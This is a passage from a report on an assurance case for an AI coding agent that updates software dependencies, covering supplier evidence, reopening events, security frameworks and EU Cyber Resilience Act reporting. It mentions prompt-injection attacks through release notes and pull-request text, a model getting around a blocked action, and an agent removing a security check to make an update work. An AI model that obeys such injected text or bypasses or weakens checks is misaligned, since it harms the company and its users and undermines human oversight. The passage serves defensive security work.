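A small change in the pipeline can turn an enforced claim into a behavioural one. If the company accepted an AI reviewer's approval in place of a person's, its first claim would depend on how often a model misses malicious code, which a test of the branch rules could not measure.

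Enforced limits can fail too. GitHub lists what would break each layer of its own agent system, and the company can write its assumptions in the same way:

| Layer | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Isolation between components | A flaw in the firewall, tool gateway, container software, kernel, hypervisor or hardware |
| Configuration | A mistaken or overly permissive setting |
| Staged execution | A badly designed stage, or an error in passing work from one stage to the next |

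The company can test its settings and stages itself. For isolation, it depends largely on other people to find and fix flaws.

### What suppliers' evidence can support

The company neither trained the model nor wrote the SDK, so it needs some evidence from their suppliers. A system card, in which a developer reports tests of its model, can help the company choose a model. A vendor's tests of its SDK can support the assumption that a correctly written deny rule works in the version tested. A security certification usually covers how a vendor runs its own service, such as who can access customers' data. It can support the assumption that the vendor protects the company's prompts, but it is not evidence of how the model will respond to a hostile release note.

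The company cannot adopt these results as its own, because it has changed several things that affect them:

- **Prompt:** The company wrote its own system prompt, which may lack warnings that the vendor's prompt included.
- **Tools:** No vendor has tested the company's tool for submitting patches.
- **Permissions:** The vendor may have tested with a person approving unusual requests, but nobody is awake to approve the nightly run's.
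- **Inputs:** The agent reads release notes and package code that the vendor's tests probably did not include.

Such differences can reverse a result. For example, Isbarov and colleagues tried to steal a token through a pull request's text, and the attack failed on GitHub and GitLab but worked on Hugging Face. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that small changes in wording can affect security evaluations of agents, which only partly reflect real deployments.

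A company can apply a vendor's bad test results to its own agent more safely than good ones. If a system card reports that a model got around a blocked action, the company should assume that its agent could do so too. A low failure rate applies only to the vendor's test conditions, but it can still help with planning. If the agent misbehaved as rarely as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks, 300 test runs would have only a 17 percent chance of producing even one case, so the company should not expect its own tests to reveal the problem.

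### Events that reopen the case

Evidence goes out of date as the agent and its surroundings change, so the company needs to know which events reopen which claims:

| Event | Why it matters | Claims to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may write worse code, or be better at escaping a sandbox | 2 and 4 |
| New SDK release | Defaults may change, including which files the SDK loads and how it saves transcripts | 2, 3 and 4 |
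| New tool or tool server | It may bring a credential or a new way to write | All four |
| New trigger, such as issue comments | Outsiders may be able to start runs and choose what the agent reads | All four |
| New configuration mechanism | A file that was only data may become an instruction | 2 and 4 |
| Change to branch rules, the review team or the app's permissions | The main branch may lose its protection | 1 |
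| New programming language | Its packages may run code in new ways or need a registry password | 2 and 4 |
| Incident, near miss or published flaw | An assumption may be false | Every claim that relies on it |

A bot can detect a new SDK version, but somebody has to read the release notes to learn that the SDK now loads another kind of file. Each claim in the assurance case also needs an expiry date, in case nobody notices a change that affects it. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.

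### Where current frameworks fit

No framework covers all four claims. Version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, published in February 2022 by the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes practices for protecting code from unauthorised changes, keeping provenance records, and reviewing and testing code. These correspond closely to the first, third and fourth claims. This version predates today's coding agents, so it does not settle whether a model can act as a reviewer or how to secure a build step that strangers' text can influence.

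*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) proposed a revision, and the comment period closed on 30 January 2026. In March, NIST still listed version 1.1 as final, so a company that cites the framework should say which version it used. According to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, the framework's AI profile, final since July 2024, adds practices specific to developing AI models. Much of the profile therefore concerns the model's supplier more than a company that only calls the model through an SDK.

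OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has published a list for agents. Giskard's *OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (2025) gives the ten categories, several of which apply to the update agent. "Agent Goal Hijack" includes hostile release notes, and "Unexpected Code Execution" is an obvious danger when installing packages. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "Identity and Privilege Abuse" as agents reusing, escalating or leaking credentials, which is the subject of the second claim. The list is a good check for forgotten threats, but it has no separate category for missing records or for ordinary code of poor quality.

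The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, announced on 1 May by the United States cybersecurity agency (CISA, 2026), supports much of the company's design. It says that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. It also tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

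The guidance refers readers to NIST's framework and SLSA but does not discuss coding agents in pipelines. It also says to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and changing an accounting program's code does not sound low-risk. The company can reply that the agent only proposes changes and a person decides, but the strength of that argument depends on how well the person reviews them.

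The guidance also recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangers in how components interact. This would help because an assurance case built claim by claim can miss dangers between workflows, such as the shared cache in the Cline incident.

### When a pipeline incident becomes reportable

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act creates legal duties. It covers products with digital elements that companies make available in the EU and that connect to another device or network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains, so the accounting program is probably in scope. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report some events since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the deadlines:

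| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | Within a month of the full notification |

An attack on the pipeline can be a severe incident even before customers receive any malicious code. Under the Act's preamble, severe incidents include those that affect a manufacturer's development process in a way that could increase users' risk. Article 14 counts an incident as severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product. If a hijacked update agent got malicious code onto the main branch, the company would probably have to report it.

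A reportable incident apparently does not need a malicious cause, since the early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious or unlawful act. An agent that removed a security check to get an update working might cause a reportable incident without any attacker. If a reviewer stopped the change before the merge, the duty to report is less clear, but Article 15 lets companies report near misses voluntarily.

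The reporting rules do not mention coding agents or require anyone to keep their transcripts. But the final report on an incident must describe its likely root cause, which would be hard to establish without the records behind the third claim. The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware, so a finding that defeats one of the first two claims should trigger an immediate alert to whoever files these reports.

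### Whether the case becomes paperwork

A common objection to assurance cases is that teams write them to get a system approved and then forget them. The people who want the agent usually write the argument too, so they tend to look for evidence that favours the agent. An auditor may check only that every claim has some evidence. Because so many events reopen the case, a busy team could easily let it go out of date while the document still looked complete.

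The company can connect the claims in its assurance case to tests that can stop the agent. It can keep the case in the repository as a file that lists each claim, its tests and the date when the evidence expires. The nightly workflow reads this file first and does not start the agent if a test has failed or the evidence has expired. For example, if an administrator gives the app permission to bypass the branch rules, that night's settings check fails and the agent does not run. Someone then has to remove that permission or change the claim in a commit that colleagues review.

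This makes neglect visible, but it doesn't ensure that the team chooses good tests. A team under pressure could widen the acceptable quality gap from five points to ten, and the version history would record the change but not prevent it. The checks can also break unnoticed, so the company should occasionally disable a control in its test repository and confirm that the nightly run stops.

Automated tests cannot show whether reviewers read what they approve. The company could measure this by occasionally planting a harmless mistake in one of the agent's pull requests, blocking it from merging even if it is approved, and recording how often reviewers notice the mistake. Reviewers should know that the company does this, and they may resent it.
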